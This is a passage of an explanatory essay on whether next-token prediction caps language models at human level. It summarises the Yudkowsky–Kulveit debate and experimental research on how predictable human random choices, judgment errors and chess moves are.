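Yudkowsky called GPT's task harder than being an actual human. Kulveit answers that brains also learn by predicting, in their case what the senses will deliver next, and that this task has no upper limit either. To predict everything that reaches your eyes, you would have to understand more or less everything that anyone could understand about the observable universe. He gives the example of a friend who analysed particle collisions for the work that detected the Higgs boson, and who needed a mental model of a huge number of collisions.

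Yudkowsky replied that he meant the task of being a human, not every task a brain could be said to attempt. Kulveit thought that comparing this with predicting text was a type error, because two tasks can't be ranked by difficulty without specifying how well each must be done. Predicting the signals from your retina well enough to live a normal life is easier than predicting internet text almost perfectly, but that isn't very informative. At more realistic levels of performance, the tasks can't be ranked, since people would fail to predict text as well as GPT-4 does and GPT-4 would fail at being a human. Kulveit adds that his phone can easily remember a random 50,000-digit number, which a person can't, but that this implies very little about which of them is smarter.

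Giving someone a hard task doesn't make them more capable, either. Kulveit offered a commenter a million dollars to prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science, and asked whether the offer had made him much smarter. The commenter said no, but pointed out that he had predicted his sensory input pretty well because he was sitting in a quiet room, and even better once he closed his eyes. A person can make their sensory input easier to predict, whereas a model in training has to predict whatever text comes next.

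### Lottery numbers

Kulveit says that a mind able to give "mongo" a 20% probability would be among the "weird and incomprehensible Gods". He expects a smart but bounded mind to spend little effort predicting what follows text such as "this is a list of random numbers", especially if inferring the process behind the numbers seems to require a lot of computation. He says the same about random mistakes, and compares foreseeing them to foreseeing lottery numbers. Systematic mistakes are different, because a predictor can often foresee them by copying the process that produces them. Some people do try to predict the lottery, but you can't infer much about their abilities from how much they would win if they succeeded.

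The lottery comparison may overstate how random people are. Lottery organisers work hard to remove every pattern. In STATtrak (2026), a publication of the American Statistical Association, the association's executive director explains that this guarantees the "house" its winnings. Nobody has designed people that way, and the same article lists human behaviour among the things in which AI finds patterns. A made-up word might carry traces of the speaker's native language or of the word before it. Kulveit's argument can still hold if using these traces for prediction takes more effort than it is worth.

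### A budget for three streams

Suppose a predictor reads equal amounts of three kinds of data and has ten units of computation to spend on learning them.

The first is ordinary prose. The predictor starts with a loss of 5 bits per character, the floor is 1 bit, and each unit of computation halves the remaining gap. The second is a record of fair dice rolls. Once the predictor assigns equal probability to all six faces, its loss of 2.58 bits per roll is already at the floor. The third is prose encrypted with a secret 128-bit key. Without the key, each character looks like one of 256 equally likely symbols, so the loss is 8 bits. With the key, the loss could fall to 1 bit, the floor for the original prose. Suppose that guessing keys is the best method, and that one unit of computation allows $10^{20}$ guesses. There are about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible keys.

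| Data | Starting loss (bits) | Floor (bits) | Expected saving from the first unit | Expected saving from the tenth unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.004 |
| Dice rolls | 2.58 | 2.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Encrypted prose | 8 | 1 | at most $2\times10^{-18}$ | at most $2\times10^{-18}$ |

The predictor could gain the most on the encrypted prose, 7 bits per character, but it should still use all ten units on ordinary prose. Even the tenth unit saves nearly two quadrillion times as much there as the expected saving from using it to guess keys.

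The gains from ordinary prose keep halving, so a predictor with a much larger budget would do better to start guessing the keys to the encrypted prose by the 61st unit. No budget would justify spending anything on the dice. Kulveit compares "mongo" to a lottery, which is like the dice, but he also says that predicting it would take an enormous amount of data and cheap computation, which makes it sound more like the encrypted prose. A future system might predict invented words from the same information if they are like encrypted prose, but not if they are like dice.

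"Worth predicting" here is measured in bits saved, which isn't the same as usefulness to people. Ward A, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, gives the example of a sentence beginning "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People would test a model on whether it knows the next word is "Kenya", but the training loss gives just as much weight to guessing "capital" after "the". A predictor could therefore fail to learn a rare medical fact because improving at punctuation saves more bits.

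### Encrypted rock-paper-scissors

Paul Christiano also expects GPTs to become much smarter than people in the limit. He also doubts that the difficulty of their task means much, because a model can keep improving at it more or less indefinitely, and GPT-4 was far from the best possible performance. He thought reaching GPT-4's actual loss was probably much easier than matching human performance at the human task.

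Another commenter asked why a task's difficulty should stop mattering just because a system is far from perfect at it. Christiano answered with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a standard encryption method. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries. But a system trained to play it that wins 33% of its games has done nothing impressive, because anyone can win a third of the time by choosing at random.

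The example shows that a system should be judged by what it took to get its actual score, not by the hardest thing its task could demand. A system that won 40% of its games over thousands of rounds would have learned something, but most likely just its opponent's habits, and learning those is far easier than breaking RSA. Language models do much better than chance at predicting text, so the game isn't a reason to think they have learned nothing difficult.

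### What bounded models leave out

Experiments support the idea that a limited model uses its capacity where it reduces loss the most. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of fictional people with ordinary web text. They chose details such as each person's birth date, university and employer at random, so a model could only memorise them. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, a model with 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) learned almost none of these details, even after seeing each person about 3,000 times. In another set of runs, a model with 410 million parameters got almost nothing right when the share was 30% or less, but its accuracy jumped to 80% when the share was 40%.

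Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. Its capacity is limited, so it uses that capacity for whatever reduces the loss most. Larger models had enough capacity for the biographies too. Information that isn't worth learning for a small model can therefore be worth learning for a large one. Kulveit himself thinks the scary difference between AI and people is that human brains don't multiply in size every few months.

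The same experiments show that what a model ignores isn't necessarily noise. Gu and colleagues found similar jumps when they replaced the biographies with exercises in calculating the slope of a line. Slopes are perfectly predictable, but a small model that saw too few examples didn't learn to calculate them.

Ignoring noise can also be difficult. In an experiment from *Physics of Language Models* (2024), one-eighth of the training text consisted of biographies that appeared 100 times each. The rest was biographies from a pool of 100 million other people, so large that the model had almost no chance to learn about any of them. This junk reduced the useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of up to 20. The reduction was only a factor of two when a special symbol marked the start of every useful biography, and marking the junk instead also worked.

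Kulveit's example has a marker of this kind, since the words "this is a list of random numbers" indicate that there is little to learn. A typo or a minor character's surname has no such marker. His claim is therefore more convincing for text labeled as random than for random details scattered through ordinary prose, which may impair a model in some way even if it never learns to predict them.

A model's own uncertainty doesn't reliably identify random outputs either, since further learning can remove some of it. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) reports that when a model trains repeatedly on the same limited text, its loss on easy tokens quickly falls to nearly zero, while its loss on uncertain ones gets worse as training continues. It proposes training less on the easy tokens and continuing to train on the uncertain ones, which it describes as critical for generalising to new text. A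 rule that skipped whatever looked unpredictable would exclude those uncertain tokens from training.

### Thinking like a person in order to predict one

Christiano also asks whether a model does its most useful thinking to work out what a person would say, or by reproducing the person's own reasoning. He suggests comparing the model's direct forecast of a news story's outcome with the forecast it reaches by predicting what a person would write while thinking the question through step by step. If the second method gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people use, which work for the model for the same reason they work for people.

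He saw advantages in both answering directly and copying human steps. A model knows things about news stories that people don't, which helps it answer directly, but copying human steps seemed to him the best way to use models for most valuable work. He expects copying to contribute almost nothing in the limit, but he also expects AI to transform the world long before then, so the question will remain empirical for the period that matters.

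Christiano's distinction suggests a more plausible argument for a human-level ceiling. If a model gets most of its useful ability from steps that people wrote down, its progress could slow once it has learned the best of them, even though better predictions would still lower its training loss.

### The direction of training

Yudkowsky said that Kulveit was criticising an argument he hadn't made, since he had only meant to rebut the idea of a human-level ceiling. Kulveit agreed that there is no such ceiling, but still thought the step from "harder than being an actual human" was invalid. In a later review of the post on the forum LessWrong, he complained that readers had overlooked the bad step because the conclusion was right and the author was famous.

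Another reader replied that Kulveit focused too much on the best possible score. On this reading, Yudkowsky's argument is about which way training pushes a model that is already about as capable as a person, not how close any model could get to a perfect score. His examples are meant to show that training still pushes such a model towards better inference.

This is a good defence of the conclusion, but it works better for the results of experiments, where training can improve a model in small steps, than for hashes and huge primes, where training gives almost no signal about how to improve. Predicting "Mongo" could be like either. A model might improve a little by learning which sounds a speaker likes, and then have nothing more to learn.

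Scott Alexander develops Kulveit's comparison with brains in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Neuroscientists increasingly think that the brain organises itself by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections when its predictions are wrong. In Alexander's deliberately simplified example, a child learns addition because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But people doing sums don't feel like they are predicting anything, and Alexander argues that we shouldn't expect a model's internal workings to look like guessing the next token either. Researchers at Anthropic found, for example, that the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break by tracking its position along spiral shapes in a six-dimensional space.

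If Alexander is right, you can't infer much about how intelligent a system can become from the fact that it learned by prediction, since people learned that way too. Reeves reaches the same conclusion in *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), using an example he credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors record cases of a new disease they don't understand, and a model that predicts their notes well enough has to work out how the disease behaves. The disease follows the same course in many patients, so learning that course saves bits in every record, whereas learning to predict a word that someone invents once saves bits only on that word.

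### Questions that divide the three views

Nobody in this debate still defends a strict human ceiling on prediction itself. The remaining disagreements depend largely on facts that experiments and forecasting records can help to settle:

- How much do a person's history and earlier choices reveal about their next "random" choice? If they reveal a lot, Kulveit's lottery comparison is misleading.
- How many human mistakes are systematic, so that a predictor can learn to expect them?
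- When models fail to predict something, how often is it random, and how often is it just too expensive to work out? More computation will help only in the second case.
- How much can models still save on ordinary text? As long as they can make cheap improvements there, they have little reason to spend capacity on invented words.
- Do models get their best answers by copying human reasoning? The more they do, the likelier it is that training on human text alone will bring diminishing returns near human level.
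- How close are the best human forecasters to the lowest achievable error? Neither Yudkowsky's argument nor Kulveit's tells us.

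## How random people are when they try to be

Kulveit's comparison of invented words with lottery numbers assumes that people can choose more or less at random. Psychologists have tested this for decades, usually by asking people to imitate coin flips or list random digits. People are rather bad at it, and their choices contain patterns that a predictor can use. How much the predictor gains depends on the data it has, which could be a few choices by a stranger, a long record of one person's choices, or even a scan of the person's brain.

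### Seven coin flips from a stranger

Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017), in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, hired people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to imitate a fair coin. Each person wrote strings of eight heads and tails. They had 30 seconds per string and were told not to flip a real coin. Their payment depended on producing strings that a computer couldn't confidently identify as human. The researchers removed 167 people who had repeated a string in more than five rounds, which left 21,975 strings from 471 people.

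People switched between heads and tails on 52.7% of flips, close to the 50% expected from a fair coin. But the previous three flips predict the next one better than the last flip alone does. People wrote heads 60% of the time after tails-heads-tails, and only 44% of the time after heads-tails-heads. They also started 57% of their strings with heads, and wrote fewer long runs and fewer lopsided strings than a fair coin would produce.

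Someone who has seen seven flips can use this to predict the eighth. Always forecasting 50% gives a squared error of 0.25, and a lookup table does better. For each of the 128 possible seven-flip histories, the table records how often heads came next, and that frequency is the forecast. With enough data, no rule that uses only those seven flips can beat it.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, report an error of 0.2441 for the table. The better of two models from behavioural economics, which assumes that people lean away from whatever they have written recently, has an error of 0.2492. That looks hopeless next to a perfect score of zero, but nobody could have come close to zero. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore calculate a model's completeness, which is the share of the achievable reduction in error that the model attains:

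$$\frac{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{irreducible}}}=\frac{0.25-0.2492}{0.25-0.2441}\approx 14\%.$$

(The introduction to their 2019 preprint gives this figure as 24%, but the preprint's table also gives 14%.) A model can be nearly complete and still predict badly. In the same paper, a standard theory of how people value gambles was 92% complete, but its error was still large because different people valued the same gamble differently.

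Psychologists had already identified the important patterns, even though the behavioural model scored low. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by applying one test after another. They gave it features from earlier research, such as the number of heads and how often the string alternates, and it achieved 93% of the table's gain. A tree with only five branching points achieved 64%, so a simple model can learn much of what is predictable from seven flips.

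But the achievable gain is itself small. If the true chance of heads after some history is $p$, the best possible squared error is

$$p(1-p)=0.25-(p-0.5)^2 .$$

A gain of 0.0059 therefore means that the chance of heads is typically about $\sqrt{0.0059}\approx 0.077$ away from one half. Someone with the table can give the likelier side a probability of about 58% instead of 50%. This lowers the log loss by about 0.017 bits per flip, from 1 bit.

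These figures slightly understate how predictable people are, because the table's 128 probabilities are estimates from limited data. In the 2019 preprint, Fudenberg and colleagues also built the table from smaller samples. Its error was 0.2592 with a tenth of the strings, which is worse than always predicting 50%, 0.2458 with half of them, and 0.2441 with all of them. In theory, estimating the probabilities should add about $128\times0.25/n$ to the error, where $n$ is the number of strings used to build the table, and the reported errors fit this closely. Subtracting the extra error puts the true minimum error near 0.2425 and the possible saving near 0.022 bits. The behavioural model would then be about 11% complete.

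The 167 people removed may have been the most predictable ones, but Kleinberg and colleagues got much the same results under other rules for whom to include. To check whether the table only captured quirks of this particular task, they applied it, unchanged, to a coin with sides labelled "r" and "2", to strings of 15 flips, and to strings that students had written for an older experiment. Its errors ranged from 0.2325 to 0.2434, so it worked at least as well on the new material.

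They also used the table to estimate whether a string came from a person or a real coin. The error on a single string of eight flips was 0.2422, again barely better than always saying 50%. Eight flips made up by a person are therefore hard to tell from a real coin's, even for someone who knows how often people write each string.

### A longer record of one person

The table doesn't show how much people differ. *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation* (Shteingart and Loewenstein, 2016) analysed sequences from 30 undergraduates who had each written 1,000 imaginary coin flips. It predicted each flip from a weighted combination of the earlier ones. The model was wrong 46% of the time when everyone shared the same weights, but 39% of the time when the weights were fitted to each person.

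People err in opposite directions when they try to be random. The previous flip clearly influenced 20 of the 30 students, but some of them tended to switch sides and others tended to repeat themselves. These habits mostly cancelled out in the pooled data, so always predicting a switch did no better than chance.

If you know that your guesses are right 61% of the time, you can give each guess a probability of 61%. Your average log loss is then 0.965 bits per flip, which is 0.035 bits less than if you gave every guess 50%. At 54% accuracy, the saving is only 0.005 bits. Knowing the person therefore makes the saving several times larger, but more than 96% of the original uncertainty remains.

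A still longer record would probably not help much, since the model's accuracy levelled off after about 500 flips. A more flexible method, which should approach the best possible accuracy given unlimited data, did no better than the simple weights. Shteingart and Loewenstein suggest that the remaining randomness could come from unrecorded outside influences, from complicated or chaotic activity in the brain as a whole, or from noise in individual neurons. They don't know how to tell the last two apart experimentally. A predictor could in principle observe the outside influences, but it would need extraordinary access to the brain to account for noise in the neurons.

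People can reveal more of their habits when they choose digits. In *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences*, Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues (2012) asked 20 students to produce two series of 300 digits from 1 to 9, one digit per second, with a seven-minute break in between. The students kept repeating favourite patterns, such as 2-1-9-6, often with a digit inserted, dropped or swapped. The researchers measured how often each pattern and its near-variants appeared in one series, then used the results to guess each next digit in the other.

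The guesses were right 27% of the time on average, compared with 11% by chance. Always guessing the student's favourite digit was right 14% of the time, so most of the improvement over chance came from using the order of the digits. Hit rates for individual students ranged from 14% to 46%. The 27% average may be slightly too high because it is for the history length that worked best.

Giving each guess a probability of 27% and splitting the rest evenly among the other digits lowers the log loss by 0.14 bits, from 3.17 to 3.03. The achievable reduction is at least this large, because a hit rate leaves out much of what a predictor can learn. For example, if a person never repeats a digit but otherwise chooses at random, you could guess the next digit correctly only one time in eight, but ruling out the previous digit would lower the log loss by 0.17 bits every time.

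Schulz, Baier and colleagues later used the same idea to recognise people (*A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation*, 2021). They collected two series of 300 digits from each of 115 people and measured how similar any two series were. When they compared a pair of series by one person with a pair by two different people, the same-person pair scored as more similar 96.5% of the time. People's preferences for particular digits were enough to reach about 92%, even though the instructions had asked them to use all digits equally often. The results were similar for 20 people who came back a week later, although that group was too small to rule out some decline.

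Recognising someone from their digits is much easier than predicting their next choice, so this result does not show that the digits themselves are highly predictable. Picking one person out of 115 takes 6.8 bits of information, which is only 0.023 bits per digit over 300 digits. A habit far too weak to predict the next digit can therefore be enough to identify the person after five minutes.

### Machines that play against people

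Being predictable is a disadvantage in games such as matching pennies, where one player tries to match the other's choice of heads or tails and the other tries to avoid a match. A player who chooses at random will break even on average against any opponent, however clever.

In the early 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine that played this game against people. It won about 53% of nearly 10,000 rounds. Claude Shannon described a simpler version in *A Mind-Reading (?) Machine* (1953). Shannon's machine distinguished eight situations, according to whether the person had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had switched sides in between. If the person had reacted the same way the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicted the same reaction. Otherwise it chose at random.

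Kleinberg and colleagues studied rock-paper-scissors games that people played against each other on a Facebook app in 2007. In 29,864 sequences of six throws, players chose rock 37.4% of the time, paper 33.6% and scissors 29.0%. They also repeated their last throw slightly more often than they would have if their throws were independent, whereas people imitating a coin switch too often. Using a lookup table of the first five throws to predict the sixth lowered the error, measured as the distance between forecast and outcome, from 0.8165 to 0.8129.

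Nearly all of that gain probably comes from people's preference for rock, and very little from the order of a stranger's last five throws. If the sixth throw follows the overall frequencies, a forecaster who always predicts those frequencies has an error of about 0.813.

A small edge is enough to win most long matches. Against those frequencies, someone who always threw paper would win 37.4% of rounds and lose 29.0%. After 300 rounds, they would be ahead about 96% of the time, as long as their opponents didn't catch on. *Multi-AI Competing and Winning Against Humans in Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors Game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that switches between several simple predictors depending on which has done best lately. It beat more than 95% of 52 people over 300 rounds each. Beating that many people takes only about eight more wins than losses per 100 rounds.

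### Reading the choice from the brain

A predictor that can observe someone's brain activity has more information, so its minimum error could be lower. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Unconscious Determinants of Free Decisions in the Human Brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008), people in a brain scanner pressed a left or right button whenever they felt like it and reported when they had made up their minds. A computer could predict which button they would press with about 60% accuracy from patterns of brain activity seven to ten seconds before the reported decision.

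The lead time is impressive, but the accuracy is no better than Shteingart and Loewenstein achieved on coin flips without a scanner. In *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, Lages and Jaworska (2012) trained a simple program on people's previous button presses alone and got accuracies similar to those from the brain scans. Some of what the scanner picks up may therefore be a trace of the last choice instead of an early sign of the next one. To show that brain activity adds information, researchers would have to test whether combining it with the person's past choices improves the forecasts.

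Prediction gets easier closer to the act. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011) recorded individual neurons in epilepsy patients who had implanted electrodes. About 0.7 seconds before the patients were aware of deciding to move, activity in those neurons predicted the decision with more than 80% accuracy. The prediction was only that the patient was about to move, not which option they would choose.

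The results so far are easier to compare in bits. For the last three rows, the saving is what a forecaster would get by using the hit rate as a fixed probability, so the true saving could be larger.

| What people chose | What the predictor used | Result | Bits saved per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails | Seven earlier flips by a stranger | Squared error of 0.2441 | 0.017 of 1 |
| Heads or tails | A model fitted to the person | 61% right | 0.035 of 1 |
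| A digit from 1 to 9 | The person's other 300 digits | 27% right | 0.14 of 3.17 |
| Left or right button | Brain activity seconds earlier | About 60% right | 0.03 of 1 |

### Why people leave patterns

According to the older explanations, people have to resist habit to choose randomly. In one of these, people follow a well-learned routine, such as counting up, and switch to another when the result starts to look too regular. Patterns appear because people don't switch often enough or don't monitor themselves well enough.

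Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, try to explain why people are too orderly when they try to be random but too erratic when they should be consistent, for example when choosing between the same two gambles on different occasions. Castillo and colleagues think both come from the way the mind explores possibilities. Statisticians often sample from a complicated distribution by local sampling, which means taking small steps from one possibility to a nearby one and visiting likely regions more often. With momentum, the sampler also tends to keep going in the same direction for a while.

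They tested this by asking people to call out random heights of men or women in the United Kingdom, then comparing each person's sequence with a shuffled version of it. Successive heights were about half as far apart as in the shuffled version. People changed direction on 47% of steps, compared with 65% after shuffling, and repeated a height 1.5% of the time, compared with 4.3%. Small steps alone would reduce the number of turns, but people turned even less often than their small steps could explain, which is the evidence for momentum.

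When asked to give heights as they really occur, most people gave answers that clustered around the middle. Answers were more spread out when people were asked to give every height equally often. Local sampling predicts this, but the theory that people only try to be unpredictable doesn't, because the least predictable sequence would use all the heights equally.

A second experiment used syllables that people had only just learned, arranged in a row or a grid. People can't have had years of habit to suppress with these syllables, but they still avoided repeats (4%, compared with 15% after shuffling) and changed direction a little too rarely. Their steps were too short in the row but not in the grid, so the results only partly matched those of earlier experiments. In computer simulations, a version of local sampling with momentum fitted the data best, ahead of a model based on switching between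 routines. The simulations didn't test another leading account, in which the mind suppresses its strongest associations, because nobody had a computational version of it.

Local sampling explains the habits that people share better than it explains the individual fingerprints that Schulz and colleagues found. It explains why 6 often follows 5, but not why one person keeps coming back to 5-7-9. It also leaves plenty of randomness, because each step of a sampler is partly chance. A predictor with an exact model of someone's sampler could identify which answers were nearby and likely, but not which one would come next.

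### Lottery draws, lottery tickets and dice

Kulveit used the lottery as an example of something not worth predicting. A draw of six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 equally likely results, or 23.7 bits of uncertainty, and a complete record of past draws doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

Many players fill in their tickets with birthdays, which favours numbers up to 31. If you know that someone picks only from those, there are 736,281 possible tickets left, or 19.5 bits. That saves 4.2 bits, far more than in any of the experiments above, but you would still guess the whole ticket correctly less than once in 700,000 tries. Choosing numbers that other players avoid won't make you more likely to win, but if you do win, you will probably share the prize with fewer people.

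People can also remove their own patterns. Someone who has to call heads or tails can roll a die and call heads whenever it lands on an even number. Each call then has the full 1 bit of uncertainty, even for a predictor with a lifetime of that person's calls, unless it can see the die. This is why Kleinberg and colleagues banned randomising devices and set a time limit. Even without a die, people can learn to be less predictable when they get feedback, as Shteingart and Loewenstein note from earlier work. The minimum error in predicting a person can therefore rise once they know that somebody is trying to predict them.

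### From digits to invented words

None of these experiments asked people to make up words. The syllables come closest, but participants chose them from a small set they had just learned. So any conclusion about "mongo" is an extrapolation, and I think the evidence supports only a rough one.

 

Knowing someone's habits probably removes more bits of uncertainty about an invented word than about a coin flip, because inventing a word leaves more room for habit. If local sampling also applies to words, each invented word should often resemble the previous one. But knowing the habits still leaves many possible words. If it narrowed 50,000 equally likely candidates to 1,000 equally likely ones, it would remove 5.6 bits of uncertainty, but the best guess would still be right only one time in 1,000.

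To assign the actual word a probability of 20% every time, Yudkowsky's imagined Mind would have to save at least 13.3 of 15.6 bits, or about 85%. The savings in the table are all below 5%. Better methods would raise them somewhat, but the levelling off after 500 flips suggests that cleverer analysis of the same kind of record won't bring them close to 85%.

The Mind also has your social media history, but the only relevant test here is discouraging. Schulz and colleagues checked whether people's birth dates, phone numbers and postal codes were unusually common or rare in their random digits, and found no significant effect. They had phone numbers and postal codes for only 20 people, and a decade of posts contains far more than three facts. Still, people's earlier digits revealed their habits while these personal facts did not, so a list of words you had previously invented might be more useful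 to the Mind than your posts.

Kulveit's lottery comparison is wrong in principle for coin flips and digits, because people's choices follow patterns, many of which a limited predictor can easily learn. But most of the uncertainty remains afterwards, so the comparison is roughly right in practice. To test whether it also holds for words, researchers could ask people to invent a few hundred each, then measure how many bits a model saves on the later words when it has seen the earlier ones, the person's posts, or both.

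## Which human errors can be predicted, and which average out

People can misspell real words, lose won chess games and misjudge the chance of a war, but they can't get a made-up word wrong. Kulveit expects a predictor to learn people's systematic mistakes and ignore most of the random ones. Which mistakes count as random depends on what the predictor knows about the person. Whether mistakes cancel when many people answer the same question is a separate issue. If they do, a model trained on all the answers might do better than any of those people.

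### Bias and noise

Suppose a question has a correct answer $t$, and people give various answers $y$. Their mean squared error has two parts:

$$E[(y-t)^2] \;=\; (E[y]-t)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y).$$

The mean squared error of a set of answers has two parts. The first is the squared bias, where bias is the distance between the average answer and the truth. The second is the variance of the answers around their average. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in *Noise* (2021), call the standard deviation of the answers "noise", so the mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared.

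*Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* gives the example of a 1906 fair where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The post concludes that the guessers' errors were all noise, with no bias. That is nearly right, since the median was off by less than 1%.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein further divide noise into three types, all of which occur in criminal sentencing. Some judges are harsher than others in general (level noise). A judge who is lenient overall may be hard on burglars (pattern noise). The same judge might also pass a different sentence in the same case on another day (occasion noise).

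Here is an example with invented numbers. The right sentence for a certain kind of burglary is 5 years, but judges give 6 on average, so the squared bias is 1. Differences in judges' general severity add 4 to the mean squared error, their personal views of burglary add 3, and day-to-day variation adds 2, for a total of 10. Now suppose a lawyer wants to predict the sentence that a particular judge will give.

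| What the lawyer knows | Lowest mean squared error of the prediction |
|---|---|
| The average sentence for such burglaries | 9 |
| Also how severe this judge usually is | 5 |
| Also how this judge treats burglars | 2 |

The lawyer can correct for the bias by predicting 6 years instead of 5. A local lawyer who has the judge's record can also anticipate the judge's dislike of burglars, which is noise to a lawyer from out of town. Even the last 2 might shrink if the lawyer knew how the judge's morning had gone.

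Averaging removes a different set of errors from those that can be predicted. If nine judges decide independently and the court averages their decisions, the noise part of the squared error falls from 9 to 1, but the squared bias is still 1. Each judge's stable quirks and day-to-day variation both average out, though the day-to-day variation is hard to predict. Bias is predictable, like the quirks, but averaging doesn't reduce it.

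### How people value gambles

Fudenberg and colleagues give figures for a similar split. In the data they used, 179 students in Zurich considered 50 gambles, each with two possible outcomes, and stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each gamble. Assuming that people value a gamble at its average payout gives a mean squared error of 103.81. Prospect theory, which allows for people distorting both the amounts and the probabilities, reduces this to 68.43 (67.38 in the 2019 preprint). Predicting the average answer to each gamble gives 65.58, roughly the lowest possible error for any rule that uses only the prizes and the odds. In root-mean-square terms, prospect theory is off by about 8.3 units of money, compared with about 8.1 for the best such rule.

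If we treat the average payout as the correct answer, about 37% of the squared error is bias that the students share, and the other 63% is disagreement among them. Not all of this error is a mistake, since a person may reasonably dislike risk. Prospect theory captures nearly all of the shared bias, but so would a theory flexible enough to fit any pattern. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang therefore propose also fitting theories to artificial data to see how much each one rules out.

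Some of the disagreement becomes predictable once the predictor knows a little about the person. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted 100 students into three groups by their answers to five gambles. They sorted another 71 students the same way, then predicted how these students would value the other 45 gambles. Prospect theory, fitted separately to each group, had an error of 57.14, and the floor fell to 55.45.

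That floor is 15% lower than the one for anonymous students, but the two come from different test sets. The new set was probably not much easier, because predicting the average payout did about equally badly on both. Still, the standard error on the new floor is about 6, so the true improvement could be much smaller or larger than 10. We also can't tell from these data how much of the remaining disagreement is stable, because the students valued each gamble only about once and might have answered differently a week later.

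People also share shortcuts when they play an unfamiliar game. Fudenberg and colleagues analysed 23,137 choices in games where two players each pick one of three options without seeing the other's choice. A simple rule predicts that people pick the option with the highest average payoff against an opponent who chooses at random, even though real opponents don't. In games where one option was clearly best by this standard, the rule was right 72% of the time, and the best possible rule was right 73%. In a broader set of games, the figures were 51% and 59%.

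### When chess players blunder

Chess is convenient for studying mistakes because computers have solved every position with only a few pieces left. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used positions with at most six pieces. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, assuming perfect play afterwards. Their data contained 24.6 million moves from fast online games between amateurs and 880,000 from tournament games between the world's strongest players.

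The best predictor of a blunder was the share of legal moves that were blunders. Call that share $\beta$. If a player is $c$ times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, the chance of a blunder is

$$\frac{\beta}{c-(c-1)\beta}.$$

This formula fits the data quite well with $c$ at about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. When half the legal moves are blunders, it gives the amateurs a 6% chance of blundering and the tournament players a 1% chance. When nine in ten are blunders, those chances rise to 38% and 8%.

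In chess, a position's difficulty can matter more than a huge difference in skill. Most amateurs are rated between 1000 and 2000, and the world's elite above about 2500. Players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions where 90% of the possible moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were.

To test how well blunders can be predicted, Anderson and colleagues built a set of 600,000 amateur chess moves, half of them blunders, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The share of available moves that were bad gave 73% accuracy on its own, and further details of the position raised it to 75%. The players' ratings alone gave 55%, and the time left on the clock alone gave 53%. Adding either one to the details of the position did not improve the prediction.

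The program also beat people at this task. In an online quiz, 720 people saw pairs of positions and were asked which one White had blundered in. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the program. But the program had a large advantage, because it had data from solved positions showing exactly which moves were blunders. That fits Yudkowsky's claim that you normally need to know the right answer to foresee a mistake.

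These results don't show that a program can predict blunders with much confidence in real games, where blunders are much rarer than in the test set. If 5% of moves are blunders and a program is 75% accurate on both blunders and sound moves, only 14% of its warnings will precede a blunder.

Skill matters more when you compare players facing the same position. In 25 positions that each had more than 500 blunders, a player's rating alone predicted whether they would blunder with 62% accuracy. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, and Anderson and colleagues found no strategic reason for this. So the best players to copy may differ from one position to another.

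### Predicting the move itself

Predicting which move a person will play is harder than predicting whether it will be a blunder, because there are usually dozens of options. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) first tried to predict human moves with ordinary chess programs. Versions of Stockfish matched at most 41% of the moves, and versions of Leela, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, matched at most 46%. The strongest version of Stockfish they tested predicted even weak players' moves better than the weaker versions did, so human mistakes are not just the mistakes a strong program makes when it calculates less.

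Maia is a chess program trained to predict human moves. Each of its nine versions learned from 12 million games by players in a narrow band of ratings. Reported peak accuracy for five of the versions ranged from 50.8% to 52.9%. Letting Maia calculate ahead lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, while showing it the previous moves raised it by about 3 points. All the programs tested predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones, but Maia was also the best at predicting blunders.

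Progress since then has been slow on this measure. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained a single model that takes both players' ratings into account. It matched 53.3% of moves, compared with 51.4% for the best original Maia on the same test. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely moves that would be as hard to predict, was 4.07, down from 4.67. This reduces the uncertainty by about 0.2 bits per move, much more than knowing a person's habits does for a coin flip, but about 2 bits remain.

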